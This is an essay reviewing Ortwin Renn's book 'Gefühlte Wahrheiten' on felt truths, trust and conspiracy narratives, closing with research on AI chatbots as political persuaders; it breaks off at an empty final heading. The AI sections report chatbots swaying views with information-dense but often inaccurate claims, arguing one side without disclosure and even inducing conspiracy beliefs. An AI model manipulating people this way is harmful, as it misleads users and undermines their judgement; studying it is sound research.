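# Ortwin Renn's "Gefühlte Wahrheiten": why felt truths displace evidence, and what that means for AI

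## The book and what it means by a felt truth

*Gefühlte Wahrheiten* ("Felt Truths") is a German book for general readers about why people trust what feels right over what researchers have tested, and what citizens, scientists and politicians could do in response. Its author, Ortwin Renn, is a sociologist who studies how people judge risks such as pesticides, terrorism or a new virus. He is an emeritus professor of the University of Stuttgart and a former scientific director of the Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies (IASS) in Potsdam, now the Research Institute for Sustainability (RIFS).

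### Three editions

Rowohlt first published the text in November 2017 as a 240-page e-book called *Zeit der Verunsicherung* ("Anxious Times"), subtitled "What drives people to populism?". In the institute's announcement, RIFS's *Anxious Times* (2017), Renn said he wanted it to help readers "regain confidence in their own powers of judgement". Two years later Verlag Barbara Budrich issued the book under its present title. *Gefühlte Wahrheiten* (Renn, 2019) has seven parts, starting with the question of what truth is and ending with a ten-point programme for the reader's own conduct.

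The third edition of *Gefühlte Wahrheiten* (Renn, 2023) has eight parts. In its preface, signed in September 2022, Renn explains that the pandemic and the Russian invasion of Ukraine prompted the revision. He kept the old chapters in outline, updated them and added a chapter on Covid-19 and the vaccination debate. A new Part V deals with mistrust, fake news and conspiracy narratives, which explain events as the secret plan of powerful people. Renn avoids the term "conspiracy theory" because these stories seldom amount to a theory. He kept the chapter on the 2015 refugee crisis because he regards the crisis as a model case of felt truths clouding judgement, and the war in Ukraine had made it topical again. Renn (2025) supplied a separate list of sources for an audiobook version.

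The book has had few reviews. The online journal literaturkritik.de reviewed it in September 2019 and liked how it connects political structures, individual psychology and group dynamics. A theological library catalogue lists a two-page review, headed *Gefühlte Wahrheiten* (2021), in the yearbook *Jahrbuch Mission*. Both appeared before the third edition, so neither covers the pandemic material.

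### Readers, aim and the "Post-X" scheme

The book is mainly for citizens who feel unsure what is true and what still counts as right. In the 2023 introduction, Renn also addresses people who meet populist claims at work, such as health workers whose patients refuse vaccination or call Covid-19 a fairy tale. In Part VII he turns to scientists and to decision-makers in politics, business and civil society. His ideal throughout is a politically mature person who sees through seductive rhetoric and weighs things up before judging. He wants readers to replace felt truths with well-founded certainties or, where there are none, to admit that nobody knows.

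Renn links the chapters with the term "Post-X", where X stands for whatever word follows the prefix. Social scientists have long spoken of the postmodern and the post-industrial, and newer coinages include post-factual, post-democratic, post-ethical and post-institutional. The Society for the German Language chose *postfaktisch* as its word of the year for 2016. Renn sees the prefix as a sign of helplessness among intellectuals, who know that the old order is over but cannot yet name the new one. Part I covers post-factual communication, and the next three parts cover a "post-experience jungle", a "post-credibility trap" and a "post-information dilemma". The diagnosis continues to the end of Part V, and the proposals start in Part VI.

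This works well enough for ordering chapters, but as a diagnosis it is hard to prove wrong, because it labels changes that nobody can yet describe. "Post-factual" is the exception, since Renn gives it a definite meaning. In *A democracy humiliated*, an English essay on the storming of the US Capitol, Renn (2021) defines it as a tendency to accept as fact what one would like to believe, even against all the evidence, and to reject evidence for whatever one does not want to be true. He says the term does not mean that people lie more than they used to.

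It is unclear whether that tendency has grown. Kumkar (2023), writing in the sociology journal *Behemoth*, calls the evidence that people are getting worse at telling fact from falsehood "shaky at best". Renn's own figures on climate change do little to settle the question. His 2023 introduction puts the share of Germans who deny or ignore human-made climate change at about 15%, but the footnote lists three surveys with different results. One from 2016 found 16%. A YouGov poll from 2019 found 5% who thought humans were not responsible and a little over 2% who saw no sign of climate change at all. The IASS's own poll for 2019 found 21% who did not believe in global climate change, three points more than in 2017. That two-year rise is the only change over time in the list. The size of the minority depends heavily on how the question is worded, and the surveys don't establish a long-term increase.

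### Why there are no alternative facts

Part I has the same title and length, 28 pages, in the 2019 and 2023 editions, so the theory of truth probably changed little. The version described here is from 2023.

Renn begins with two photographs, taken from the same spot, that the television host Chuck Todd showed side by side in January 2017. People fill the photograph of Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009, while the one of Donald Trump's in 2017 shows large empty areas. Trump's press secretary, Sean Spicer, had said that Trump's audience was the largest ever to witness an inauguration. When Todd asked Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway about this claim, she replied that Spicer had given "alternative facts".

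Renn's answer depends on separating facts from truth claims. A truth claim is a statement meant to describe reality, or the causes at work in it, correctly. Truth claims can conflict, as when one person says that the earth goes round the sun and another says that the sun goes round the earth. Both cannot be right, so deciding between them requires a method such as an experiment, a measurement or careful observation. For the inauguration, the method is as simple as counting the people in two photographs taken from the same position.

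Because anyone can miscount, Renn adds a condition that philosophers of science call intersubjective. The result stands if everyone who can see and count, and who does the check without lying or acting strategically, must arrive at the same answer. The bigger the gap between the two counts, the clearer the result. After the check, one statement is true for the time being and the other is plainly false, so the two were alternative truth claims beforehand but never alternative facts.

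The argument is convincing about the crowd, since one larger crowd is enough to refute a claim to the largest ever. But Spicer's word was "audience", which can include people watching on a screen, and Renn's German translation turns it into a crowd (*Menschenmenge*). The photographs refute the claim about the crowd, but not the one about the audience. The condition of good faith also matters more than the example suggests. If a claim is established once all competent and honest people accept it, then anyone who disputes it can be dismissed as incompetent or dishonest, and the test can never fail. This danger is small with photographs, because it is easy to find out whether someone can count. Checking a vaccine trial takes years of training and access to the data. Most citizens will never do it, and have to decide whether to trust the people who did.

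Kumkar objects to the choice of example. He argues that many so-called alternative facts do not have the form of a real truth claim, so the puzzle is what difference truth makes in such exchanges, and better counting does not solve it. Renn comes close to conceding this when he calls Conway's phrase at best an awkward answer, meant to distract from an obvious error or even a lie. If so, the crowd count refutes Spicer but not Conway, because her phrase was not an attempt to describe the crowd.

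### "I am cold" and "humans are aggressive by nature"

Unlike a head count, many statements depend on how the speaker feels. Suppose one person in a room says "I am cold" and another says that it is far too warm. Renn argues that the two contradict each other as claims about the room, because it cannot be cold and warm at once. But both can be true as reports of how each person feels. He calls such reports subjective truths or, after the book's title, felt truths.

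The test of a felt truth is authenticity, meaning that the speaker really believes what he or she is telling the others. A person who complains of the heat may be comfortable and just want to stop the other person from turning up the radiator and running up the bill. The complaint would then be false as a felt truth, whatever the thermometer showed.

Renn's third example is the sentence "humans are aggressive by nature". It is about everyone, so a speaker's sincerity cannot settle whether it is true, and no agreed method can either. Every human being grows up in a community that teaches rules about aggression, so researchers cannot observe what people would be like without that teaching. Renn adds that even in the natural sciences, many statements cannot be strictly proven by experiment and remain hypotheses. The sentence is hard to test more because it is so broad than because research is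 limited, and a narrower claim, such as that a particular school programme reduces fighting, can be tested.

Postmodern theories of knowledge, as Renn summarises them, hold that people can only record what they perceive as individuals or what their group has agreed to call true. On that view, there are alternative truths. Renn rejects both this and naive faith in science, and looks for a position between them. His hard cases are whether Germany has reached the limit of its capacity to integrate refugees, and whether more direct participation by citizens improves political decisions. He says neither question has an answer as clear as the head count, but that this doesn't leave people free to choose whichever truth they like. The refugee question may also be hard because "limit" is partly a judgement about what a country should put up with, which measurement can't settle.

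### Provisional truth and the three shifts

In a footnote, Renn says he follows critical rationalism, the philosophy of science associated with Karl Popper. It holds that tests can expose false statements but can never finally prove a true one. That is why, in the example of the photographs, the false claim is plainly false while the true one is only provisionally true. In *Kommunikation und Glaubwürdigkeit von Wissenschaft und Politik in der Coronakrise*, a later chapter on communication during the pandemic, Renn complains that experts offered certainties and had to correct them two months later, as happened with masks. He advises scientists to always add that knowledge is true only for now, because otherwise science will lose credibility in the long run.

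In Part I, Renn then names three shifts in how scholars understand knowledge, and says that readers need all three to find the middle position. The first is the linguistic shift, the idea that people recognise, order and interpret the world through language, which Renn traces to the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and J. L. Austin. In his example, the eye receives only reflected light, from which it builds up contours and colours, and people learn from their upbringing that a certain pattern is a tree or a table. Creatures whose senses picked out molecules would divide up the same world differently. The 2021 essay extends the point to the formal languages of chemistry and mathematics, which express some facts well and others badly or not at all.

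The same essay explains the other two shifts. The complexity shift is the recognition that many phenomena come from nested chains of causes that even the best experts struggle to untangle. Renn's example is the regional effects of climate change, which models can only approximate. The stochastic shift replaces "if A, then B" with "if A, then B, C or D, each with some probability, but definitely not E".

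Complexity and stochastic shifts are easy to confuse because both lead to uncertainty. In his later lecture slides, *Gefühlte Angst oder echte Bedrohung?*, Renn (2025) separates chance variation, which is to be expected in any statistical estimate, from a lack of knowledge about how causes work. A fair coin has only the first kind of uncertainty, because people understand how it works but can't predict the next toss. Rainfall in one valley forty years from now has both kinds, and more research can reduce only the lack of knowledge.

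The essay argues that uncertain claims still differ in plausibility, so uncertainty does not make truth arbitrary, though people often conclude that it does. This is the best part of the theory. Some claims are absurd and cannot be true, some are possible in theory but so unlikely that one can almost rule them out, some are possible but improbable, and some are nearly certain. The important words in the stochastic formula are "definitely not E", because a scientist who cannot say which of B, C and D will happen can still say that E will not.

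This ranking deals with complexity and chance. It is less useful for the linguistic shift, which concerns the terms people use to pose a question. Two groups can agree on every probability and still disagree about what happened because they describe it in different words. Renn acknowledges in the preface that facts need interpretation and that two interpretations can differ without either being false, but he offers no comparable scale for ranking interpretations.

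### One concept or two?

In Part I, a felt truth is a sincere report of one's own feeling or perception, and sincerity is all it needs. The rest of the 2023 edition uses the term differently. The preface introduces the topic with people who protest against Covid-19 measures on fantastic grounds, and with supposed expert reports that call the virus an invention of the drug industry. It also mentions felt truths about refugees. In his introduction, Renn asks whether offenders are more common among refugees in Germany than in the German population. Unlike a report of feeling cold, the answer is a truth claim about the world, and Renn treats it as one. He thanks a colleague for help in finding data on crime by foreigners and refugees, and the audiobook's source list includes several years of the federal police's crime statistics.

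The narrow definition also doesn't fit the book's aim of helping people move from felt truths to well-founded certainty, because somebody who sincerely feels cold has no need to make that move.

The term has two senses, and Part I defines only one of them. The two are connected, though Renn does not explain how in his definition. In the broad sense, a felt truth is a statement that a person sincerely holds true because it fits their experience or perception, whether or not it would survive a test. The believer's mistake is to test "refugees are making this town dangerous" as if it were "I feel unsafe in this town", taking the honesty of the feeling as proof of the claim. The feeling may be real, which is partly why crime statistics alone so often fail to persuade. The 2021 essay similarly describes a public that treats right and wrong as a matter of "gut feeling".

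The broad sense matches the book's title and most of its cases. It still requires sincerity, which excludes much of what people call fake news. Spicer's statement about the crowd was a felt truth only if he believed it. Someone who makes up an expert report on vaccines is lying, but the report can become a felt truth for a reader who finds that it fits their views and passes it on.

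## Why felt truths win: uncertainty, emotional needs and lost trust

Renn explains in steps why felt truths succeed. Modern problems are too complex for people to check against their own experience, so they depend on experts. The experts disagree and revise their views, which weakens trust in them. People then fall back on intuition, which favors stories that sound plausible. Parts II and III of *Gefühlte Wahrheiten* deal with experience and trust, but the details here come from Renn's English book chapter *The Systemic Risk Perspective* (2022), which goes through the same steps.

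### When experience stops helping

People look for the cause of an event close to it in time and space. Renn considers this prudent in everyday life, where someone who falls ill after a meal has good reason to suspect the food. But it fails with what he calls systemic risks, such as climate change or a financial crash, because many causes interact across borders and the damage may come suddenly after years of apparent success. In his example, an expert tells a driver that the car's exhaust may contribute to a flood in Bangladesh. The driver finds this far-fetched, and a conspiracy story can sound more likely.

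The driver can't check firsthand either. Nobody can see the ozone hole or taste whether beef contains the prions that cause mad cow disease. Renn says only toxicologists have any idea whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer.

As evidence that intuition misleads, Renn reports that about 78% of Germans think life has become riskier over the past two decades. Yet road deaths in Germany fell from close to 22,000 in 1972 to 3,059 in 2019. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Renn also argues that systemic risks are now far more dangerous than the accidents that rich countries have learned to control. If so, people who say life has become riskier may be right, depending on which risks they had in mind. Renn's better example is that in 2010 more than 67% of Germans were worried about genetically modified food, which was hardly on sale in Germany.

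Science answers in probabilities, which many people take as a reason to rely on their own intuition. In the book's preface, Renn adds that disciplines start from different questions and often reach different answers. During the pandemic, virologists warned against relaxing the rules, while economists and education experts wanted to ease them step by step. They could disagree without either side being mistaken, but people who wanted a single answer from science didn't get one, and some looked for certainty elsewhere.

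### Vagabond trust

Someone who cannot check a claim has to decide whom to believe, and Renn describes three ways of doing so. In one, people stay loyal to a group, such as scientists, and adopt whatever it tells them. In another, they trust nobody, assume that everyone speaks out of self-interest and demand zero risk, which in practice means leaving everything as it is. Renn thinks right-wing populists benefit from this attitude when they promise to bring back the golden days.

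Most people, he says, do neither. They practise "vagabond trust", which moves from one speaker to another based on superficial cues. He illustrates it with a typical German talk show about glyphosate. An industry spokesperson says that it is safe, a Greenpeace campaigner says that it kills bees and causes cancer, an official explains that the dose matters, and an actor says how shocked they are that things are so bad. Afterwards most viewers can't recall a single argument, but they remember whom they liked. A week later they may like someone else. Renn argues that repeatedly changing their minds is unpleasant and makes people insecure, so they rate the risk higher than they would if they had understood the arguments or left the matter to somebody else.

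The talk show is an illustration, not a study. As evidence of declining loyalty, Renn cites established parties that lost their voters almost overnight, but voters who leave a party may still believe scientists. He acknowledges that scientists are still rated most trustworthy in almost all surveys in Europe, Japan and the United States. Trust drops sharply when the scientist works in a factory or a genetic engineering lab, which suggests that people consider who pays the expert, a fairly sensible cue for somebody who can't assess the research.

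Renn's chapter on Covid-19 communication also complicates the chain. In early 2020, the first of the four phases he describes, researchers knew least about the virus, yet Germans' trust in both science and politics rose. It fell from the autumn, when people began to argue about closed schools, ruined businesses and loneliness, and the state premiers used the argument to present themselves as the better crisis managers. Science lost a little credibility, while confidence in politicians' ability to solve problems dropped drastically. So uncertainty alone did not destroy trust, which fell once there was open conflict over what to protect.

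### What a conspiracy narrative offers

Renn says a conspiracy narrative has three advantages for people who no longer trust the official explanation. It gives them cognitive certainty, because they can now make sense of confusing events. It relieves them of their own setbacks and disappointments, which he describes as regaining self-efficacy, the sense that one can affect what happens. It also brings them recognition and a place in a community of like-minded people. Populists promise the same things to anyone who feels that official politics neglects their interests.

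Renn says believers are seldom paranoid, but share a feeling of being at the mercy of events and of having lost out through globalisation, digitalisation and the shift to sustainable living. Nearly everyone wants certainty, self-efficacy and belonging, including Renn and his readers.

It's hard to see why a story in which hidden powers control everything would make people feel more able to act, though it may free them from blame for their failures. Joining a protest might make them feel more capable, but it would do so with or without the story. Renn also admits that these narratives are not simple and can take many hours to master. If so, they appeal less because they are simple than because they give a definite answer, that a culprit planned what happened.

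Cause and effect are harder to establish. Believers often feel powerless, and that feeling may have led them to the story. But believing that secret powers run the world is also a good reason to feel powerless, and losing a job could produce both the belief and the feeling. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over several years and see which came first, or reduce some participants' sense of control in an experiment and compare their beliefs with those of a control group. Even then, they would have shown only that unmet needs attract people to such stories. Renn's word "advantages" implies that believers also end up more certain and less alone, which needs separate evidence.

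### How many people believe it

Renn opens the preface by reporting that around 11% of Germans believe "secret powers" steer the world, and that a further 19% think it likely that such powers at least conspire in the background. He names neither the survey nor its year. A combined figure of 30% would mix convinced believers with people who only find the idea likely. "Secret powers" could also mean anything from a world government to corporate lobbyists.

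The share of climate sceptics depends even more on the definition. In the YouGov poll that Renn cites, 49% of Germans said humans were mainly responsible for climate change and 36% said partly responsible. If everyone who doubted or denied that humans are the main cause counted as a sceptic, the share would rise from about 7% to about 43%.

If Renn's chain is right, such beliefs should spread as problems become more complex and trust weakens. But Kumkar (2023), in *Die Wahrheitskrise als Krise gesellschaftlicher Selbstverständigung*, cites long-term studies that found no marked rise in agreement with conspiracy statements in the United States and Western Europe over recent decades. Joke answers also inflate the figures for fringe theories.

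The first year of the pandemic was a rough test of whether leaving the three needs unmet is enough to produce conspiracy belief. It made life more uncertain, took away people's control over their daily routines and kept them apart. But in *Alternative Fakten*, Kumkar cites a long-running study of media trust in Mainz. At the end of 2020, agreement with its sample conspiracy statements was at its lowest since the surveys began, and trust in established media was at its highest.

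Renn could reply that trust was still intact in the first phase, so few people needed another explanation. He could add that an average can fall while a minority becomes more extreme. Both replies are reasonable, but if the first is right, emotional needs matter only where trust has already failed, and Renn would have to explain lost trust before anything else.

Worry about falsehood, however, is widespread. In a 2021 survey for the media regulator of North Rhine-Westphalia, which Kumkar also cites, 82% feared that political disinformation endangers democracy. Brichzin, Kronau and Zey (2023), in *Theorie und Wahrheitskrise*, call this a truth crisis "of the second kind", a crisis in how people perceive society's relation to truth. They point out that such a crisis would be a sign that people care more about truth.

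### Refugees and crime after 2015

Renn's model case is the question of whether offenders are more common among refugees than among Germans. The federal police statistics he lists run from 2013 to 2019, covering the years before and after the refugee arrivals of 2015. Looking up the figures is less simple than it seems.

The police crime statistics count suspects, not offenders. CORRECTIV's *5 Fakten dazu, was die Polizeiliche Kriminalstatistik aussagt* (2026) explains that they record cases the police have passed to prosecutors, and a case stays in even if the prosecutors drop it. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Flucht als Sicherheitsproblem* points out that they cover only the bright field (*Hellfeld*), the offences that come to light through a report or a police investigation. The number of suspects also rises when the population grows, so a larger refugee population would produce more suspects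 even if refugees were no more likely to offend than before. The police category of "immigrants" also covers more people than refugees. According to *Crime in Germany as Portrayed by the Alternative for Germany (AfD)*, in 2018 it included people whose deportation the authorities had suspended and people in the country illegally.

Foreigners make up a larger share of suspects than of the population, as Adema and Alipour (2025) state in an article for the ifo Institute, an economic research institute, but researchers dispute the explanation. DIW Berlin, another economic research institute, argues in a commentary that the risk factors are social and economic circumstances, education and experiences of integration, not origin or skin colour. Wollinger and Bögelein (2025), in *Kriminalität im Kontext von Migration*, add that people who share a nationality may have nothing else in common, so nationality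 can hardly explain their behaviour.

The model case is therefore less clear-cut than the book suggests. Foreigners do appear disproportionately often in police statistics, but it doesn't follow that their origin makes them criminal. The AfD, a right-wing populist party, describes immigrant crime as embedded in "family, clan and cultural structures", which gives voters a definite culprit. Denying the imbalance won't convince anyone who has looked up the statistics.

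Renn reports that people are most anxious about crimes by refugees in areas with the lowest share of refugees. He sees the same pattern for crime in general, where people with the least experience of it fear it most because they rely on competing commentators on television and social media. This fits the chain well, but there are other possible explanations. Areas with few refugees may have older residents or different politics, and living near refugees may reduce fear more than television increases it. Measuring fear in the same towns before and after refugees moved in would help to distinguish between these explanations.

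Fear can also grow among people who know a place from experience. In a Hannover survey reported by the newspaper FAZ, only 14% felt safe in the city centre at night in 2024, half the share five years earlier. The article also cites a national survey in which almost one in three people feared becoming a random victim of violent crime, up from one in seven three years before. Neither figure is about refugees. In another commentary, DIW Berlin complains that the public debate confuses actual safety, the feeling of safety and the role of immigration.

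### Kumkar's smokescreens

Renn assumes that people who repeat false claims mostly believe them. Kumkar doubts this. He describes "alternative facts" as smokescreens in a polarised argument, which people use when the facts are already clear but accepting them would force an unwelcome choice. Someone who objects to climate policy can't easily say that nothing should be done about a catastrophe, but they can cast doubt on whether there is one, which avoids the choice and lets everyone carry on as before.

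Kumkar's best evidence is that the claims contradict one another and the people making them don't object. He and a colleague studied a discussion of Covid-19 measures on the AfD's Facebook page. Some users called Covid-19 a cold or the annual flu, some said it was too contagious for masks to help, and others suggested that it might not exist. They did not argue about these contradictions, and they agreed that the official version was a front for the government's real plans. Kumkar finds the same pattern in a 2009 report by an organisation of climate change deniers, whose summary states that warming is not happening, that solar winds are causing it and that a warmer world would be desirable.

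Kumkar's other argument is about behaviour. Tens of millions of Americans told pollsters that Donald Trump was the victim of election fraud, but fewer than 10,000 took to the streets on 6 January 2021, and afterwards went back to their daily lives. Kumkar concedes that people can hold a belief without acting on it. He also cites an experiment in which Trump's keenest supporters endorsed the claim about the inauguration crowd to signal their loyalty. If Kumkar is right, fact-checking has a drawback, because every refutation treats settled knowledge as still open to debate.

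Renn's account can answer part of this. The Facebook users disagreed about the virus but shared one definite claim, that the government was deceiving them, and they may have sincerely believed it. That claim could give them certainty and belonging even if the details didn't fit together. Some people also made sacrifices for their beliefs, which people don't usually do for a debating tactic. Renn puts convinced opponents of vaccination at up to 15% of Germans, and they refused the vaccine even when this shut them out of much of public life.

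A figure in one of Renn's footnotes also counts against Kumkar, at least for ordinary citizens. In the 2019 survey with the highest share of climate sceptics, 81% of the sceptics supported Germany's shift to renewable energy, compared with 93% of those who accepted climate change. If denial were mainly a way to avoid climate policy, far fewer sceptics should have supported the shift. But respondents could express general approval without giving anything up, and their answers might change if the question mentioned higher bills.

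Renn does not adequately account for people who endorse a claim to signal loyalty without believing it. Their behavior fits his idea of belonging, but they do not hold a felt truth.

Researchers could separate the two accounts by paying people for correct answers. Those who were only showing loyalty should switch to the accurate answer, while sincere believers should stick to the false one and lose the money. Researchers could also refute a claim and see whether people defend it. A believer has a reason to, whereas someone who only wants to create doubt can drop the claim and raise a different one. The results may well differ between speakers and listeners. Kumkar mostly studies people who make such claims in public, from a press secretary to Facebook commenters, while Renn writes about people who hear them and have to decide what to believe.

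## Digital media, echo chambers and AI-made misinformation

Where people hear a claim, and who else is listening, affects whether they believe it. Part IV of *Gefühlte Wahrheiten*, whose title translates as "Trapped in echo rooms: the post-information dilemma", deals with digital communication. It is 26 pages long in both the 2019 and 2023 editions. Renn sets out the core of the argument in his later chapter on Covid-19 communication.

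### How echo chambers are supposed to work

Renn argues that on social media, the line blurs between what is factually correct and what somebody merely claims is correct. Users hear so many competing voices that they struggle to judge the evidence.

Renn describes echo chambers as forums where people meet only others who think as they do. Because they get only confirmation there, they no longer feel cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding a belief while facing something that contradicts it. Renn considers this a serious loss, because both democracy and a person's ability to learn depend on contradiction and argument.

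This argument combines a claim about what people see with a claim about how they learn, and the second is weaker than it sounds. Someone who feels dissonance can get rid of it by changing their mind, but also by deciding that the other side is lying. In Renn's own history of the pandemic, once the vaccination campaign got going in 2021, convinced opponents of the vaccine heard from all sides that they were wrong but learned little from it. Renn says the argument drove people further apart.

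The blurring of truth and assertion is also older than social media. Renn's online sources for Part IV include a report on the prize-winning journalist who invented stories for the news magazine *Der Spiegel*.

### What the studies measured

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 quantitative studies of echo chambers on social media. Of these, 76 supported the idea, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. By a simple count, most of the studies support Renn's view, but the results depend heavily on the method.

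Most of the studies (85) analysed platform data. A typical one downloads posts from Twitter or Facebook and draws a network in which each user is a point and each follow, like or retweet is a line. The researchers then use an algorithm to find clusters and set a threshold above which a cluster counts as an echo chamber. These studies usually find one, because people tend to connect with others like themselves. However, retweets mostly show approval, so a person who reads the opposing side every morning but shares only posts from their own side would look completely isolated from opposing views.

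Whether a study finds separate camps can depend on the country and even on which connections between users it maps. One study in the review found such camps among Catalan members of parliament when it mapped their relations on Twitter, but not when it mapped their retweets. Another found them among Hungarian users but not Polish ones.

Studies that cover newspapers and television as well as social media, however, mostly find no substantial echo chambers, since few people get all their news from one place. Many of these studies rely on surveys, and respondents may overstate how varied their reading is. An earlier review of 55 studies, which Hartmann and colleagues discuss, also found that echo chambers appeared clearly in data recorded by the platforms but not in people's own reports.

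Renn says that people in echo chambers meet *only* like-minded people. This is a claim about exposure, and studies of exposure mostly count against it. But the evidence for Germany is thin. Much of the research is about the United States, with its two big parties, and the review left out studies that were not in English. It also found little research on messaging apps, where a closed group can be far more uniform than a public feed.

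Platform design also matters. Facebook users tend to see more partisan news than Reddit users. On the Chinese platform Weibo, one study found that reposting drove people apart while commenting brought them closer, which fits Renn's view that argument is useful.

The review describes an experiment that bears on whether echo chambers keep people from learning. During the 2020 US presidential campaign, researchers reduced the amount of like-minded content that some Facebook users saw. Such content was common on the platform, but reducing it had no measurable effect on how polarised the users' beliefs and attitudes were. The experiment covered only one platform and one election, and many voters had made up their minds long before. Still, if echo chambers kept people from learning, showing users less like-minded content should have had some effect.

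The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines an echo chamber differently, as a group that actively discredits outsiders, so that its members can hear opposing views often and still believe none of them. This definition would suit Renn better because it would explain the vaccine opponents and fits his argument about lost trust. However, Hartmann and colleagues found that hardly any study had measured echo chambers in this sense.

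### What generative AI changes

Renn finished revising the book two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The source list for the 2025 audiobook contains no title about AI, chatbots or deepfakes. The closest sources are a 2020 article by Michael Latzer and Natascha Just on how algorithms govern the internet and two chapters from a 2007 collection called *Mit Bildern lügen* ("Lying with Pictures"). Applying the book's account to generative AI is therefore an inference by people other than Renn.

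Lying was easy before AI, as Sean Spicer's claim about the inauguration audience shows, but replying to thousands of people individually and addressing each person's objections took a lot of work. AI has made this easy, along with writing fake expert reports in correct scientific language, which Renn already complained about during the pandemic.

Realistic fakes cause trouble for Renn's theory of truth. His test of the inauguration claim was to count the people in two photographs, which works only if both photographs are genuine. Somebody now has to establish that first, and most viewers will have to rely on an expert even in this easy case, much as they do with the vaccine trial.

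Because fakes exist, people can also dismiss real pictures as fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit was made with AI, although reporters and thousands of supporters had been there. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage liars gain this way the "liar's dividend". They can gain it without using AI, as long as their audience knows what AI can do. This is probably the change that matters most for Renn's argument, because it weakens true claims as well as strengthening false ones.

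Tailoring messages to individuals, by contrast, has mattered less than many people feared. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested it in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which nearly 77,000 people had more than 91,000 conversations with 19 language models about 707 political issues (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Each tenfold increase in a model's computing power increased persuasion by about 1.6 percentage points. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more convincing, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*. Tailoring the message to the individual had a much smaller effect.

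### Facts persuade, including false ones

In the 2025 study, chatbots changed the most minds when they packed their arguments with facts and evidence. The researchers checked nearly half a million of the chatbots' claims and found that the denser an argument was with information, the less accurate it tended to be. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) points out that even accurate claims can mislead by what they leave out.

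A second set of experiments compared AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The conversation typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

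| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it barely helped. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

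Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of checkable claims explains the result. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. But 13 data points are few, and the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. It is also unclear whether each extra claim adds to the effect, whether more claims make it likelier that one will convince the listener, or whether a long list simply makes the case look strong.

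Participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had made things up. False claims were as closely linked as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

In another experiment, the AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

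Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

### When people know that a chatbot wants to persuade them

These participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. An everyday chatbot could argue for one side without disclosing it, so it matters whether people resist more once they know. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British policy issues, all chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60 issues, by at least 2 points on each, while a plain label made little difference.

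The result fits Renn's point that people trust scientists less when they work in industry.

### Talking to people who believe in conspiracies

If conspiracy narratives meet emotional needs, facts alone should do little to weaken them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. One group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to that evidence, while a control group talked to it about an unrelated topic. The first group's belief in their chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false.

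The same team ran follow-up experiments to find the cause. The effect disappeared when they told the AI to persuade people without facts and evidence. It persisted when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so greater trust in machines than in people does not fully explain it.

This result fits poorly with Renn's account, because belief fell even though the AI gave nobody a community or a feeling of control. Feelings did not stop these people from responding to evidence. Perhaps nobody had answered their actual reasons before, since a friend or a doctor seldom knows the details of an obscure theory about the moon landing. But a 20% drop leaves most of the belief in place, and people who join a paid survey may be easier to persuade than those who have built their social life around a theory.

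The same method works in the other direction. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to *adopt* conspiracy beliefs.

Feeling and evidence are therefore harder to separate than Renn's account suggests. Viewers in his talk-show example forget every argument and remember whom they liked, but in the text experiments arguments mattered a great deal. Most of the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, and they did no better than those who led with information. Yet participants could not tell good information from bad. They responded to the feeling of being well informed, a kind of felt truth that Renn does not describe and that rests on many apparent facts.

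This evidence supports Renn's belief in the value of contradiction more than his picture of the echo chamber. Changing the mix of posts in a feed had no measurable effect, but a patient reply to a person's own reasons did. An agreeable chatbot could instead reinforce people's views, creating an echo chamber without a social network. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes an experiment in which American voters talked for about six minutes to a bot that supported either Trump or Harris. Those whose bot supported their own side came away with stronger views.

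### AI in election campaigns

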